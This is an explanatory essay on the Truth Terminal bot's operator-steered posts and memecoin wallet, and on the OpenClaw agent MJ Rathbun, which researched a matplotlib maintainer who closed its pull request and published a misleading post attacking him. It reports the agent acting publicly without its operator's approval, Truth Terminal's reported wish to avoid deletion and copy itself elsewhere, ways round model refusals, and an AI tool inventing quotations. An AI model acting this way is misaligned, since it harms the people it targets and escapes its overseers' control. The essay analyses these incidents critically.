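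Ayrey's method seems to have given him more control than this. He told Agnew that he navigates "down into branches of novelty", which suggests that he picked a continuation, had the model carry on from there, and picked again. With four options at each of five points, he could arrive at any of 4⁵ = 1,024 posts while reading only 20 fragments. The finer the steps, the closer this comes to ordinary writing, since someone who chooses each next word from a list of every English word is writing the post. But if Ayrey just took the first option each time, he hardly steered the model at all. It is not known how fine his steps were or how often he chose between the options with care.

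Selection only works if the drafts vary. If every draft is about coins, the operator can only choose which coin post to publish or publish none. Ayrey complained of this situation in October, and it means that traders had taken over part of his control by flooding the context. But they would have had to flood it very thoroughly. If nine in ten drafts mentioned a coin, the chance that at least one of an evening's ten drafts didn't would again be 65%, so an operator who wanted to avoid the subject could still do so on most evenings and post nothing on the others. Ayrey's "100%" may well have been a figure of speech, but if it was exact, his only alternative to posting about coins was to post nothing.

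People's choice of which drafts to publish can also change what the model writes later. Ettinger reports that Ayrey was monitoring the bot in real time to reinforce its learning, and CoinDesk reports that traders' posts went into its training data. If a tenth of a model's drafts mention coins but two thirds of its published posts do, and the operator trains it further on those posts, the next version will mention coins in far more than a tenth of its drafts. In his post of 21 October, Ayrey said that the audience's reactions also put "evolutionary pressure" on the bot's character.

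None of this explains why the model wrote about Goatse, which nobody had planned. Ayrey hadn't wanted the crude, attention-seeking manner that the coding error produced. He said the model told him early on that it didn't want to be deleted, and Pirate Wires adds that it wanted to get itself onto other computers. Ayrey called himself "not a crypto person at all", and the coin seems to have surprised him. A sceptic on X, whom Ettinger quotes, said the bot had been "coached into saying dumb shit". That fits what the traders did, but it fits Ayrey much less well, because there is no evidence that he deliberately steered the bot towards a token.

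The view that nobody planned the bot's obsessions is therefore largely correct about the drafts, but it explains much less about the account, which people followed and traded on. Ayrey wasn't sure what to count as the agent. He suggested to Agnew that it might be the model, or the ideas that had led people to make coins about them, or the bot as a whole, with him selecting the branches. He added that the arrangement didn't fit neatly into the usual talk about agents.

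### Leaving it running

The evidence against Ayrey is clearer on the fourth form of direction, because he knew what was happening. He told the bot about the coin himself, and his complaint about the branches shows that he understood the effect of the tags. The account stayed up, and according to Pirate Wires, people went on to make thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour and wrote to it nonstop about them. By March 2025 he had built a filter that reduced its dealings with crypto.

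He could have acted sooner. Token addresses are long strings of random characters, so a rule that dropped any mention containing one would have been easy to write. Traders could have got round it by using only the coin's name. He could also have paused the account for a week.

In his defence, he warned people on 21 October, when he disclosed his own GOAT holdings and said he was doing so to protect those who had followed the hype without understanding how the system worked. He promised to explain it in a roadmap, a research paper and an artist's statement. By then the coin was already worth several hundred million dollars, so the warning came too late for many of its intended audience.

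In the same disclosure, Ayrey promised not to trade on his "insider knowledge of how the token operates". He saw the bot's drafts first, so he knew before the market did which coin it was about to mention. An outside observer of a fully independent bot would have no such knowledge.

### Who could spend the money?

The bot had a wallet from July, but for months outsiders could not easily tell who was using it. Ettinger found that whoever controlled the wallet holding Andreessen's bitcoin had moved most of it through a series of other wallets. He could not see whether or how the bot was interacting with the wallet. The bot's wish list to Andreessen had included $20,000 to $30,000 for its own "financial security" and a stipend for its creator. Over the weekend of 12 October, Ayrey said he would add a feature that let the bot see its balance and act on it.

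Nine days later, Ayrey wrote that he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity. He said he would leave its holdings as they were until a transparent system of governance was in place. He also wrote that there was a strong pull towards letting the bot make its own transactions, and that some people were pushing the idea of it as a crypto agent, but he thought this was the least interesting part of the project. IQ.wiki's entry on the bot says that some copycat GOAT tokens were removed from the wallet while the real ones were kept. Ayrey presumably did this himself, since he managed the wallet.

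In January 2025, Ayrey set up a foundation and a treasury to take over the wallet, the intellectual property and the running of the bot. A review had found him legally responsible for all three, according to *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025). The foundation could hire staff and buy processors, and Ayrey's goal for the year was to make the bot a "sovereign, independent entity". Pirate Wires reports that the bot can enter into contracts with the help of human custodians, whom the article doesn't name, and remarks that Ayrey was at least "committed to the bit" of treating it as sovereign.

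A foundation of this kind seems unlikely to make the bot independent. It changes which people hold the key and sign the contracts, and it may well protect the money from Ayrey's creditors or from Ayrey changing his mind. But the bot can still only generate written requests, which a custodian can refuse. There is no sign that by 2026 the bot had any control of the wallet that a person couldn't override.

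At least one large sale took place. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey sold the bot's Fartcoin privately, on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". In the headline, the founder is the seller. Selling privately makes sense for a big holder because selling into the public pools would push the price down. Whether the sale kept to the October promise depends on whether the new governance was working by then.

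Making a bot independent of its developers takes some effort. *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, by the AI developer Nous Research, points out that a developer can control an agent's memory, the loop that runs it, its accounts and its underlying model, and calls the result a "puppet show" as long as the developer does. The group's own agent, TEE HEE, was an attempt to hand over these parts one by one, starting with its account, though it still posted every 30 minutes because its makers had set it to. Ayrey had handed over very little of Truth Terminal in October 2024. He had trained its model, had the log-ins to its account and managed its wallet.

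## What did a coding agent do to the matplotlib maintainer who rejected its code?

MJ Rathbun could act without anyone checking first, whereas Truth Terminal could only write posts, and Ayrey seems to have chosen most of the ones it published. MJ Rathbun had a command line, a blog and its own GitHub account, and its operator had set it to find and fix faults in scientific software. It shares its name with Mary Jane Rathbun (1860–1943), an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans, and a reader of Shambaugh's blog traced the account's profile picture to her. Her specialty fits the OpenClaw users' habit of putting crabs and lobsters in their agents' names.

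### The pull request

Python programmers download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh had noticed that it used a slow method to combine lists of numbers. To draw a chart with the x-values 1, 2, 3 and the y-values 4, 5, 6, for example, the program needs the pairs (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6). NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work, has a function called column_stack that builds these pairs by taking a number from each list in turn. Another function, vstack, copies each list whole and puts one under the other. Reading the result by columns instead of rows then gives the same pairs, and this method takes less time.

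Shambaugh wrote this up as issue 31130, with the solution and his timings, and reserved it for newcomers under the "good first issue" label. On Tuesday, 10 February 2026, MJ Rathbun took it on. Rathbun (2026), in *First Open Source Contribution*, told the story on the agent's blog that day. The agent had written a script that replaced all 52 uses of column_stack, spread over 20 files, and submitted the result as pull request 31132. Matplotlib's automated tests failed almost immediately, because the two functions handle tables differently from simple lists. The agent then reduced the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. (A post dated the next day counts only three places in three files, so either the agent cut the change again or one of the counts is wrong.)

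The blog post also gives three rules for making the swap safely. One of them, that two tables can be swapped in the same way as two lists, is wrong. If two tables have 19 rows and 3 columns each, `column_stack` puts them side by side, which gives 19 rows of 6 numbers. The agent's replacement puts one under the other and turns the rows into columns, which gives 3 rows of 38. The agent presented this rule as something it had learned, a few lines before warning that mechanical replacements are dangerous. The mistake probably never got into the final pull request, since that version passed the tests.

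Shambaugh's later record of the agent's activity includes the pull request in a stretch of work that started on Tuesday evening. Edwards and Orland's article for the technology site Ars Technica, *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, placed the pull request on the Monday, which must be wrong.

### Two hours of "war"

Shambaugh saw from its website that the account belonged to an OpenClaw agent and closed the pull request, explaining that "this issue is intended for human contributors". He considered this routine. Agents and people pasting in AI output were sending matplotlib's volunteers more poor code than they could review, so the project already required any new code to have a human contributor who could show that they understood it.

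The agent responded in the early hours of Wednesday, 11 February. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) lists the steps it took and many of the commands. In the step labelled "Research the target", the agent requested Shambaugh's GitHub profile and then searched for everything he had filed or submitted to matplotlib. It found at least seven accepted pull requests in which he had made the library faster. It then wrote a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", published it on its blog, and left a link on the closed pull request.

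In the comment with the link, the agent told Shambaugh to judge the code, not the coder, and ended with "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The first link didn't work, so the agent deleted the comment and reposted it with the correct address.

*Two Hours of War* has the same date as the attack. In it, the agent called the attack a "counterattack" and listed "Research is weaponizable" as a lesson. It planned to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", perhaps appeal to the other maintainers, and record future incidents to support a case for AI contributors' rights.

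Shambaugh replied under the pull request, at length and quite gently. He wrote that people and agents were still working out how to deal with each other, so "I will extend you grace and I hope you do the same." He explained the policy again and said that anyone who disagreed with a decision could ask about it. A personal attack like this would normally lead to an immediate ban, he said, but he wanted to see how the first case of its kind developed. He couldn't tell how much a person had been involved, but wrote that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible regardless.

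By Thursday, 12 February, the agent had posted an apology but left the attack online, so anyone who searched for Shambaugh's name could still find the accusations without the apology. Willison noted the same day that the agent was still active in several other open-source projects and blogging as it went. One of those projects was PySCF, a quantum chemistry library.

Shambaugh published his own account that Thursday. It reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and within an hour or two of the story becoming popular there, someone had created a crypto coin called RATHBUN. He suspects the coin was made by opportunists with no connection to the agent, much like those who minted GOAT. The agent made no further personal attacks. Its operator kept it running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh, and the GitHub account then became inactive.

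### What the attack accused him of

The post correctly said that Shambaugh had closed the pull request because an agent had submitted it, and that he hadn't reviewed the code. Readers who checked those two points might well have trusted the rest. But the agent didn't mention that he closed it because the maintainers had set the task aside for people learning to contribute. It presented the project's policy as one man's decision that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". It also wrote that he had not closed the request "because it broke anything", without mentioning that the request's first version had broken the build the day before.

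Rathbun accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy because matplotlib had accepted a change of Shambaugh's that made something 25% faster, while Shambaugh closed Rathbun's, which made something 36% faster. The 36% is a fall from 20.63 to 13.18 millionths of a second per call, so it takes about 134,000 calls to save one second. If drawing a chart takes 50 thousandths of a second and includes 100 of these calls, the whole chart gets about 1.5% faster. You therefore can't tell from percentages for two different pieces of code which change was more useful. The 36% figure may not even be Rathbun's own measurement, since Shambaugh had already done the timing for the issue and Rathbun mentions only a script that checked whether the swap was safe.

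A larger problem with the charge of hypocrisy is that Shambaugh followed the rule he applied to others, whether or not it was a good rule. It required that a person who understands the change stand behind it, and his own pull requests met that requirement.

The agent then turned to Shambaugh's motives, introducing this part as "what I think actually happened" and attributing a thought to him in quotation marks: "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" A few lines later it dropped the caution and said that his motive was "insecurity, plain and simple" and that he was protecting "his little fiefdom". But Shambaugh had found the improvement himself, worked out how to make it, and left it with instructions for a beginner to carry out. Someone afraid of losing this kind of work to others would be unlikely to do that.

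Shambaugh also says that the post presented invented details as fact, and that the agent looked beyond GitHub for personal information and used it to argue that he was "better than this". The commands listed in *Two Hours of War* all query GitHub, so the agent must have used another tool for the wider search.

The agent made its complaint in the language of civil rights. It called the closing of its pull request "prejudice" and "discrimination", and asked whether the project would welcome contributions from anyone, "human or AI". Readers of open-source discussions know this language well, and many have had a stranger reject their work for what seemed like a bad reason. The comparison fails even if we treat an agent as a contributor with claims of its own. Discrimination is unjust when it excludes someone for an irrelevant trait, but being human was relevant here because the task was meant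 to teach a person who might stay with the project.

Shambaugh wrote that, in security terms, the episode was an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". Most software is built from other people's libraries, so a maintainer who gives in to pressure can let bad code into thousands of programs. That danger is real, although the code here was harmless and the maintainers did not give in. His comparison with blackmail is weaker. A blackmailer threatens to publish something unless the victim pays or obeys, but the agent published at once, and the research it documented used Shambaugh's public record. He worried about what a similar agent could do with a secret.

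### Was the agent right about the code?

Rathbun argued that "performance is performance" and that the mathematics is the same whoever wrote it. This is the agent's best argument, and it is a strong one. Open-source projects have long accepted code from people they know only by a username. If two pull requests contain the same lines, users benefit equally from either. A ban on agents also gives operators a reason to hide what their agents are. MJ Rathbun's website disclosed that it was an agent, which is how Shambaugh could identify it and apply the rule.

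The maintainers' first answer was that they had meant this task for a beginner. Shambaugh could easily have made the change himself, but they wanted a beginner to go through the process with help and perhaps come back for something harder. If an agent does the task, matplotlib gets a few faster lines of code but loses a chance to train someone. In *First Open Source Contribution*, the agent had listed finding more "good first issue" tasks as a next step, so it would have used up others as well.

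Another answer, which applies to all code, is that a volunteer has to examine a change to judge its merit. An agent can replace 52 function calls in 20 files in minutes, but the result may be wrong, as this agent's first attempt was. The automated tests caught that error, but they can miss errors that nobody thought to test for. The rule that a person must understand the code moves some of the checking back to whoever submits it. This would be useful even if agents were right as often as people, because they could still submit far more code than the volunteers could check.

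Shambaugh reports that the maintainers later discussed the change itself and decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth the effort. The agent's code would therefore have failed on merit as well, which weakens the agent's claim that prejudice had deprived matplotlib of a valuable improvement. Nobody knew this when the request was closed, so it doesn't justify that decision.

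John, a commenter on Shambaugh's blog, argued that if the change wasn't worth merging, it would have wasted a human beginner's time too, and that refusing it on technical grounds would have avoided the dispute. Another commenter, Iori, replied that a person could at least have learned from the feedback. Both have a point. The maintainers had offered newcomers a task without first checking that the change was worth merging, which could easily have annoyed someone. A technical refusal would also have removed the agent's main complaint, that there was "no technical review", though nobody can know whether the agent would then have dropped the matter. But John's remedy would require maintainers to do a technical review of every agent's pull request, which the rule was meant to avoid.

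Matplotlib has kept the restriction and spelled it out in its *Contributing guide*. Under the mid-2026 version, contributors may use AI to understand existing code, get ideas for a solution or proofread a comment, but agents may not open issues, submit pull requests or comment. AI-generated pull requests for "good first issue" tasks will be closed. The form for new pull requests also includes a question about whether and how the contributor used AI. Since an operator can leave that question blank or answer it falsely, the form mostly helps with honest people who haven't read the policy.

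### How many people believed it?

The attack failed to get the code into matplotlib but had some success in damaging Shambaugh's reputation. He wrote on 13 February that about a quarter of the comments he had seen across the internet sided with the agent, and he called the agent's post effective for that reason.

His figure is an impression. He didn't say how many comments he read or how he counted the ones that criticised both sides. Commenters are also a small and unusually opinionated share of readers. Not everyone who sided with the agent believed its story about his insecurity, since some think projects should accept good code from any source.

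He also noticed that the agent got most of its support where people had linked directly to its blog, and that readers who started with his post or the full GitHub discussion were less likely to take its side. The reactions on GitHub fit this. According to Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-written reference site, the agent's comment under the pull request got 7 thumbs up and 245 thumbs down, so fewer than 3% of the votes were favourable. Those voters had the maintainers' explanation on the same page. But many of them probably maintain or contribute to such projects, and some may have agreed with the principle but disliked the insult. The gap between 3% and a quarter therefore can't be attributed entirely to what people had read.

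It is still a plausible part of the explanation. Checking the agent's story meant opening the issue, reading the policy and looking through Shambaugh's earlier work, which takes much longer than reading an angry post. Shambaugh himself pointed out this imbalance and noted that he was a private person. Until recently, few people would have spent hours researching a volunteer programmer to write 1,100 words against him, but the agent did it overnight.

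### The invented quotations in Ars Technica

Ars Technica, a news site that sided with Shambaugh, then published more false statements about him. Edwards and Orland's article treated the attack as a small preview of a social problem to come, but it presented several passages he had never written as quotations from his blog. One was a warning that false content "can become part of a persistent public record".

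The maintainer had set up his blog to block AI programs from reading it. He guessed that someone at Ars had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool to collect quotations or write the whole piece, and that the tool had made up plausible quotations when it couldn't open the page. On the afternoon of Friday, 13 February, a long-time staff member wrote in the site's forum that Ars had withdrawn the article and was investigating. The site then admitted in a statement that AI had generated the quotations. Its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility.

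The statement drew more than 1,300 comments, which Shambaugh saw as evidence that the normal system still worked. Readers knew whom to blame, and the publication had to answer them because it depended on their trust. He had no such way to put pressure on MJ Rathbun, whose operator was anonymous. But the system worked only after Ars had published the invented quotations, and they might still be there if Shambaugh had not read the article and recognized that he had not written them.

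When Ars withdrew the story, it said only that the story did not meet its standards, which led some people to doubt the attack itself. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it.

The made-up quotations in the Ars article did Shambaugh little harm in themselves, since they were sensible and resembled his real views. But they were in one respect more deceptive than the agent's post, because nobody could have told from the article that they were false, while readers of the post could tell when the agent was guessing at his thoughts.

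### Would a hiring tool repeat the charges?

Shambaugh mainly feared how other machines would react to the post. He thought a person who found it would probably be confused and ask him about it, but an employer might have a chatbot review his application, and the chatbot might find the post, "sympathize with a fellow AI" and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite.

An OpenClaw agent called Ember took Shambaugh's side entirely in comments that its operator posted on his blog. Ember had read his version, though, and what a chatbot reports about someone depends heavily on which pages it can open. The blog of the agent that had accused Shambaugh was open to every program, while his own blocked them, so a hiring tool could have read the accusations but not his reply. He spent some time trying to turn the block off but couldn't work out how.

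He also tested the fear by asking several chatbots to research the affair. Many of them broke off the conversation, and he attributed this to safety filters and the sensitive subject. Two of his readers had a simpler explanation for Claude. They said people had been filling the agent's GitHub pages with a piece of text that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue, so Claude stopped when it read that text. A chatbot that stops doesn't repeat the accusations, but that may be little comfort to an applicant whose name makes it stop.

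Shambaugh's main protection was that his account spread further than the agent's. Schneier (2026) repeated Shambaugh's summary word for word in *Malicious AI*, published on a well-known security blog on 19 February, and linked to a *Wall Street Journal* article about the case. Any person or program that searches for Shambaugh's name will still find the episode, but many of the pages describe him as the target of an attack. The AI Incident Database's *OpenClaw* page lists the case as incident 1373 and states that the agent "allegedly" published a "personalized accusatory blog post".

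He was also unusually well placed to respond. He had used Claude Code on his own computer and had been following OpenClaw, so he knew an AI agent had written the post and didn't have to worry about an obsessive stranger turning up at his door. Long before the attack, he had removed his details from companies that sell personal data, frozen his credit reports and been careful about what he published under his real name. He had several free hours on the day of the attack to write a reply.

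He told an interviewer for the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* in mid-2026 that he had been partly lucky. The agent had identified itself as an agent, and it didn't write like a person. He expects writing style to become a much less reliable clue. It also helped him that reporters covered the case as the first of its kind, which they are unlikely to do for other maintainers once such cases are common.

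No employer or hiring tool is known to have held the post against him. The documented harms are smaller: the hours he and the other maintainers spent on the dispute, insults from strangers, false quotations in a major publication, and a lasting link between his name and an accusation of prejudice. By the summer, at least one professional magazine had called him a hero in a headline.

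## What in the agent's set-up led it to publish an attack?

MJ Rathbun's operator anonymously published the agent's personality file in mid-February 2026 and described how they had set the agent up. Shambaugh reproduces much of this account. It may not be true, but outsiders have little other evidence about the set-up. The operator thought of the agent's work on scientific software as "a kind of social experiment".

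### A schedule, a blog and a standing reply

The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one that hosts it. It had its own accounts and no access to the operator's, so a mistake couldn't expose the operator's personal data. But its job required internet access and a GitHub account, and the sandbox didn't protect the people it reached through them. The operator thought that, at worst, maintainers could close the pull request and block the account.

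The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Outsiders therefore can't tell which model wrote the attack, or whether one model did the research and another the writing. This matters because models differ in what they refuse. Shambaugh wrote that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post for someone who asked on their websites. The commenter "ag" thought this proved little, since someone who wanted such a post would ask for an emotional argument against discrimination instead. An agent could get round a refusal in the same way without anyone intending it. In its own notes, MJ Rathbun described the post as "calling out the gatekeeping", and a model is much less likely to refuse that than a request to smear a volunteer.

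On the operator's instructions, the agent created and managed scheduled jobs for almost everything, including checking GitHub for mentions, looking for new projects, submitting changes and responding to issues. It could therefore respond without a person prompting it when Shambaugh closed the pull request.

The operator also told the agent to build a website and blog frequently about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. This made the agent's reports to its operator public. An employee who feels badly treated might complain in a weekly report to the boss, who might tell them to forget it, but anyone could read MJ Rathbun's reports, including the person it complained about.

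Blogging was routine for the agent. Late on the day of the attack, it posted *Afternoon Ops* (Rathbun, 2026), which covered plans for a comment system and a news feed, and two small repairs it might make to the scientific packages PyMatGen and AiiDA. It had also tried to register on GitLab, another code-hosting site, but could not continue without a preferred username, which it was apparently waiting for someone to choose. Less than a day earlier, it had published its 1,100-word post about Shambaugh without waiting for anyone's input.

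The operator's messages were mostly short, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported that somebody had mentioned it or commented on a pull request, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me."

That reply may have mattered more than anything in the personality file. The agent was bringing comments to its operator, and the operator was teaching it to stop. Once the answer has appeared several times in the agent's context, it works like a rule against asking. The operator said the only guidance in the other direction, "you should act more professional", came after the attack had drawn negative feedback. The agent also wrote, in a comment that Shambaugh quotes but considers confused, that it was told to stop arguing with maintainers after the incident.

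### The personality file and the default

MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md is about 300 words long and is clearly based on OpenClaw's default. Parts of the February 2026 default appear on a web page titled *interview with creator of openclaw*, and OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* gives the full text from a few months later. The table combines these two sources.

| Subject | OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file |
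|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is | "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Opinions | "Have opinions." | "Have strong opinions." |
| Problems | Try to work it out, then ask | "Always figure it out first", then ask |
| Disagreement | "You're allowed to disagree" | "Don't stand down." |
| Public acts | "Be careful with external actions"; ask when in doubt | No rule |
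| Privacy | "Private things stay private." | "Don't leak private shit." |
| Free speech | No rule | "Champion Free Speech." |
| Anything else | No rule | "Everything else is fair game." |

The most important difference between MJ Rathbun's file and the default is probably that Rathbun's has no rule about public acts. The February default already included an instruction to be careful with "emails, tweets, anything public". The advice to ask when in doubt comes from the Boundaries section of the later copy, and may have been worded differently at the time of the attack. The section existed by then, because ClawDocs' *SOUL.md Guide*, an unofficial manual, listed it that month as one of six in the official template. Rathbun's file has no Boundaries section.

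OpenClaw has since changed the default to "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." This might not have prevented the attack, even though the wording seems to cover it, because an agent told to blog frequently could easily conclude that somebody had asked for the post.

The line in MJ Rathbun's file about being a God gives the agent a rank. To an agent of that rank, a maintainer's rejection would seem to be the maintainer's mistake, not a sign that the agent had something to learn, as it might be for a beginner. The agent's public profile, *About MJ Rathbun*, makes a milder claim to status, "profound expertise" in five programming languages. It also names contributing to open source as one of the agent's two main ways of connecting with people, and says the agent hopes to earn cryptocurrency to pay for its own use of language models.

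The instruction "Don't stand down" is followed by "If you're right, you're right!", which doesn't help the agent check whether it is right. The next sentence is a warning not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Shambaugh did neither when he closed the request, but a model with that warning in its context can easily treat anyone who refuses it as a bully.

The instruction that begins "Call things out" is milder when read in full. It applies when someone is about to do something dumb, and it says the agent should choose "charm over cruelty". Read narrowly, it covers only the operator's mistakes. The agent's phrase "calling out the gatekeeping" suggests that it applied the instruction to strangers too, but the phrase is common online and the model could have picked it up anywhere.

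The free-speech line in the agent's set-up may have made a public complaint look like exercising a right, though it has no obvious connection with a rejected pull request. The First Amendment limits what the American government can do, and matplotlib's maintainers hadn't stopped the agent from saying anything.

The first part of the file's "Only Real Rule" is "Don't be an asshole". Most people would say the attack broke it, but the rule is vague, and people who believe they are fighting discrimination rarely think it applies to them. The second part, about leaking private information, didn't rule out a search through Shambaugh's public GitHub record. The third part, "Everything else is fair game", permits whatever the first two don't forbid.

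Some lines in the file don't fit the attack. The file makes brevity mandatory, but the post ran to 1,100 words and had very little charm. A language model takes the whole file into account along with everything else in its context, and may ignore any part of it, rather than executing it like a computer program. This is a problem for every explanation of the attack that relies on the file, because anyone who knows the outcome can pick out only the lines that fit.

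### From a closed pull request to a hostile post

The operator has not released a log of the session, so any account of the agent's steps is a plausible reconstruction. The commands come from the agent's post *Two Hours of War*. The reasons are partly guesswork, because the agent wrote the post afterwards and a model can be wrong about why it did something.

The agent probably found Shambaugh's closing comment during a scheduled check of its mentions. The program then sent the model the personality file, any saved notes and the comment, which reserved the issue for human contributors. The agent had rewritten its code earlier when the automated tests failed, but this time there was nothing in the code to fix. Rathbun recorded the closure under the words "Obstacle encountered" and described it as "purely based on contributor identity".

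MJ Rathbun's file includes advice to respond to obstacles by reading the documents, checking the context and searching before asking for help. The agent searched, but the commands it listed were for looking up Shambaugh and the pull request, not matplotlib's policy on AI. It found that he had made the same kind of improvement himself and concluded that he was a hypocrite. A more careful agent might have stopped there and asked why the project had closed the request. The file also includes advice against hedging, and in the post the agent accordingly moved from guessing at Shambaugh's motives to stating them as fact.

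The agent could have asked its operator what to do next, but it had learned not to. Its instructions were to respond to comments itself and to document its dealings on GitHub in its blog. A post about Shambaugh did both, and publishing it took the same few commands as any other entry. A reader of Shambaugh's blog, "snickerbockers", suggested that because Shambaugh had cited the agent's website as evidence that it wasn't a person, the agent tried to solve the problem there. This is possible, but the standing instruction to blog is enough to explain the choice of outlet.

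Before anyone outside had seen the file, Shambaugh guessed at a similar sequence. He imagined that the operator had described the agent as a "scientific coding specialist" and left the default lines in place, and that the agent then took the rejection as an attack on its identity and on its goal of being helpful. He was close about the identity, though the real file was more extreme than he had imagined. But the file omits the default's first principle, "Be genuinely helpful". It keeps only the part of that principle about skipping polite openings, with "Just fucking answer" now at the end.

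### Who wrote the combative lines?

Shambaugh says the operator may have written the file more or less as published, or the agent may have edited it into that form.

The misspellings are the best evidence that the operator wrote parts of the file. Language models rarely write "Your a scientific programming God!" or "1st ammendment", and Shambaugh thinks both lines sound human. The file also requires the agent to tell its user about any change, so if the operator didn't know about an edit, either the agent broke this rule or the operator didn't read what it reported.

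However, the default text includes an invitation for the agent to change the file, and many of the lines look machine-written. The operator claims to have given the agent very little direction and not to know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared or changed. They had connected the agent to Moltbook early on, and assumed the file had gradually changed as the agent used the site.

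This kind of drift can happen without any intention. Suppose an agent whose file contains "Have opinions" spends an evening on Moltbook among agents that complain about how people treat them. At the end of the session it updates its file, following an instruction in the file itself, and changes "Have opinions" to "Have strong opinions". The next day the model starts from the stronger version, so it argues more, gets into more disputes, and has more reason to add a line about not backing down. Each edit is small, and only someone who compares the file with last month's copy would notice how much it has changed. MJ Rathbun had at most a few weeks to drift this way, because OpenClaw and Moltbook were both so new, but an agent on a schedule can run many sessions in a week.

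A third possibility is that the agent rewrote its SOUL.md because its operator asked it to. OpenClaw's manual offers a message for livening up a SOUL.md, called the "Molty prompt". Six of the nine "Core Truths" in MJ Rathbun's file match that prompt almost word for word, including the lines on brevity, swearing and humour. The prompt also specifies a closing line about being "the assistant you'd actually want to talk to at 2am", and MJ Rathbun's file has the similar phrase "a coding agent you'd actually want to use for your projects".

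The pronouns in one line also suggest that the agent turned its operator's request into a promise of its own. The prompt is written in the operator's voice: "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so." MJ Rathbun's file has "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", although the rest of the file addresses the agent as "you".

If the operator did use the prompt, it could also explain why the caution about public acts disappeared. The prompt's instruction to delete corporate-sounding rules covers anything that could appear in an employee handbook, and "be careful with external actions" could appear in one. An operator who only wanted a less boring assistant might have removed that line, though the caution could still have survived in AGENTS.md, the file for operating rules.

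None of this proves that the operator used the Molty prompt. The earliest dated copy is in a post on the business forum Indie Hackers (2026) from 14 February, three days after the attack. The manual's version includes a correction to a file name that some website had turned into a link, so the text had probably circulated elsewhere first, but it is unclear for how long.

It is unclear who wrote two combative lines in the prompt, the same two that the operator couldn't date. The misspelling "ammendment" in the line about free speech suggests that a person typed it. "Don't stand down" could have come from the operator or the agent. Its mention of bullying by "humans or AI" would fit an agent that had been arguing with other agents on Moltbook, or an operator who had watched it do so.

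The line against standing down could even have been written after the attack. The operator published the file about a week later, and the agent had kept running for six days in between, able to edit the file throughout. An agent that had just written "Fight back" in a list of lessons might well have added a rule against standing down. If so, the line can't have helped cause the quarrel. Dated earlier versions of the file would show when the line was added, and Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the operator came forward.

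In a late post about its configuration file, the agent wrote, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." It had no record of the edits in its context, so its answer was a guess. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote several lines and the agent added others. The file's overlap with the Molty prompt fits that view, and suggests that much of the wording may have come from OpenClaw's community.

### No jailbreak, and no proof either

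MJ Rathbun's file is a page of plain English and contains no jailbreak (text crafted to defeat a model's safety training). For contrast, Shambaugh quotes a jailbreak written for the model Grok 2, in which the user demands a haiku, then a divider made of symbols, then a long answer in the voice of a rebel genius. The blogger Theahura, whom Shambaugh also quotes, suspected that the lines about God and free speech had triggered the attack, but called the file "a very tame configuration".

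One case cannot support the claim, made in a heading in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, that the file "drove the agent's aggression". The agent worked on other projects that week and made no other personal attacks, so if the file stayed much the same throughout, it did not produce an attack every time. The standing reply, the order to blog and the choice of model could also have contributed.

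A researcher could separate these causes by giving the same model Shambaugh's closing comment many times in a sealed copy of GitHub, changing one thing at a time, such as the personality file or the standing reply. If the default file led to an attack in 1% of runs and MJ Rathbun's file in 5%, the researcher would need roughly 300 runs with each file to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

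Even a low rate could do a lot of damage. Suppose that an agent with this set-up attacks someone after one closed pull request in 50, and that maintainers close 20 of its requests. The chance of at least one attack is then

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

If a thousand people ran such agents, there would be about 400 attacks, but two thirds of the operators would never see one and could truthfully say that the same file had caused them no problems.

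Two readers who were building their own agent software blamed the agent's design. Nenad N wrote that MJ Rathbun's only safeguards were in its personality file. Curtis said that his program would have held the attack as a draft until the operator approved it. Both had a product to promote, but Summer Yue's deleted e-mails support their point. Curtis's check would still have depended on the operator reading the draft, and this operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

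## Did the operator direct the attack?

The operator's habit of answering "you respond, dont ask me" shows how MJ Rathbun could have attacked Shambaugh without an order. It doesn't show that nobody gave one, since the operator could have typed something else that night. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh described three ways the post could have come about and gave his odds for each:

- Autonomous operation (75%): the agent wrote and published the post, and the operator neither asked for it nor saw it beforehand.
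- Direction by the operator (20%): the operator told the agent to write the post, or saw it coming and approved it.
- A human posing as an AI (5%): no agent existed, and a person wrote the post or had a chatbot write it in an ordinary chat.

These odds are the victim's own judgement. Shambaugh had spent days collecting evidence and knew how such agents work, but he gave no calculation and had called the attack autonomous all along. The 75% also covers cases as different as an operator who wrote a combative personality file and then left the agent unsupervised, and an agent that gradually edited its own file until it was combative. Someone who accepts the figure can therefore still think the operator is largely to blame.

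### Was there an agent at all?

The best evidence against an impostor is the record of the account's GitHub activity. Robert Lehmann sent Shambaugh a spreadsheet that showed how to extract this record, and Shambaugh then collected a fuller version. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared 8 hours into this stretch, which also included the original pull request and the apology.

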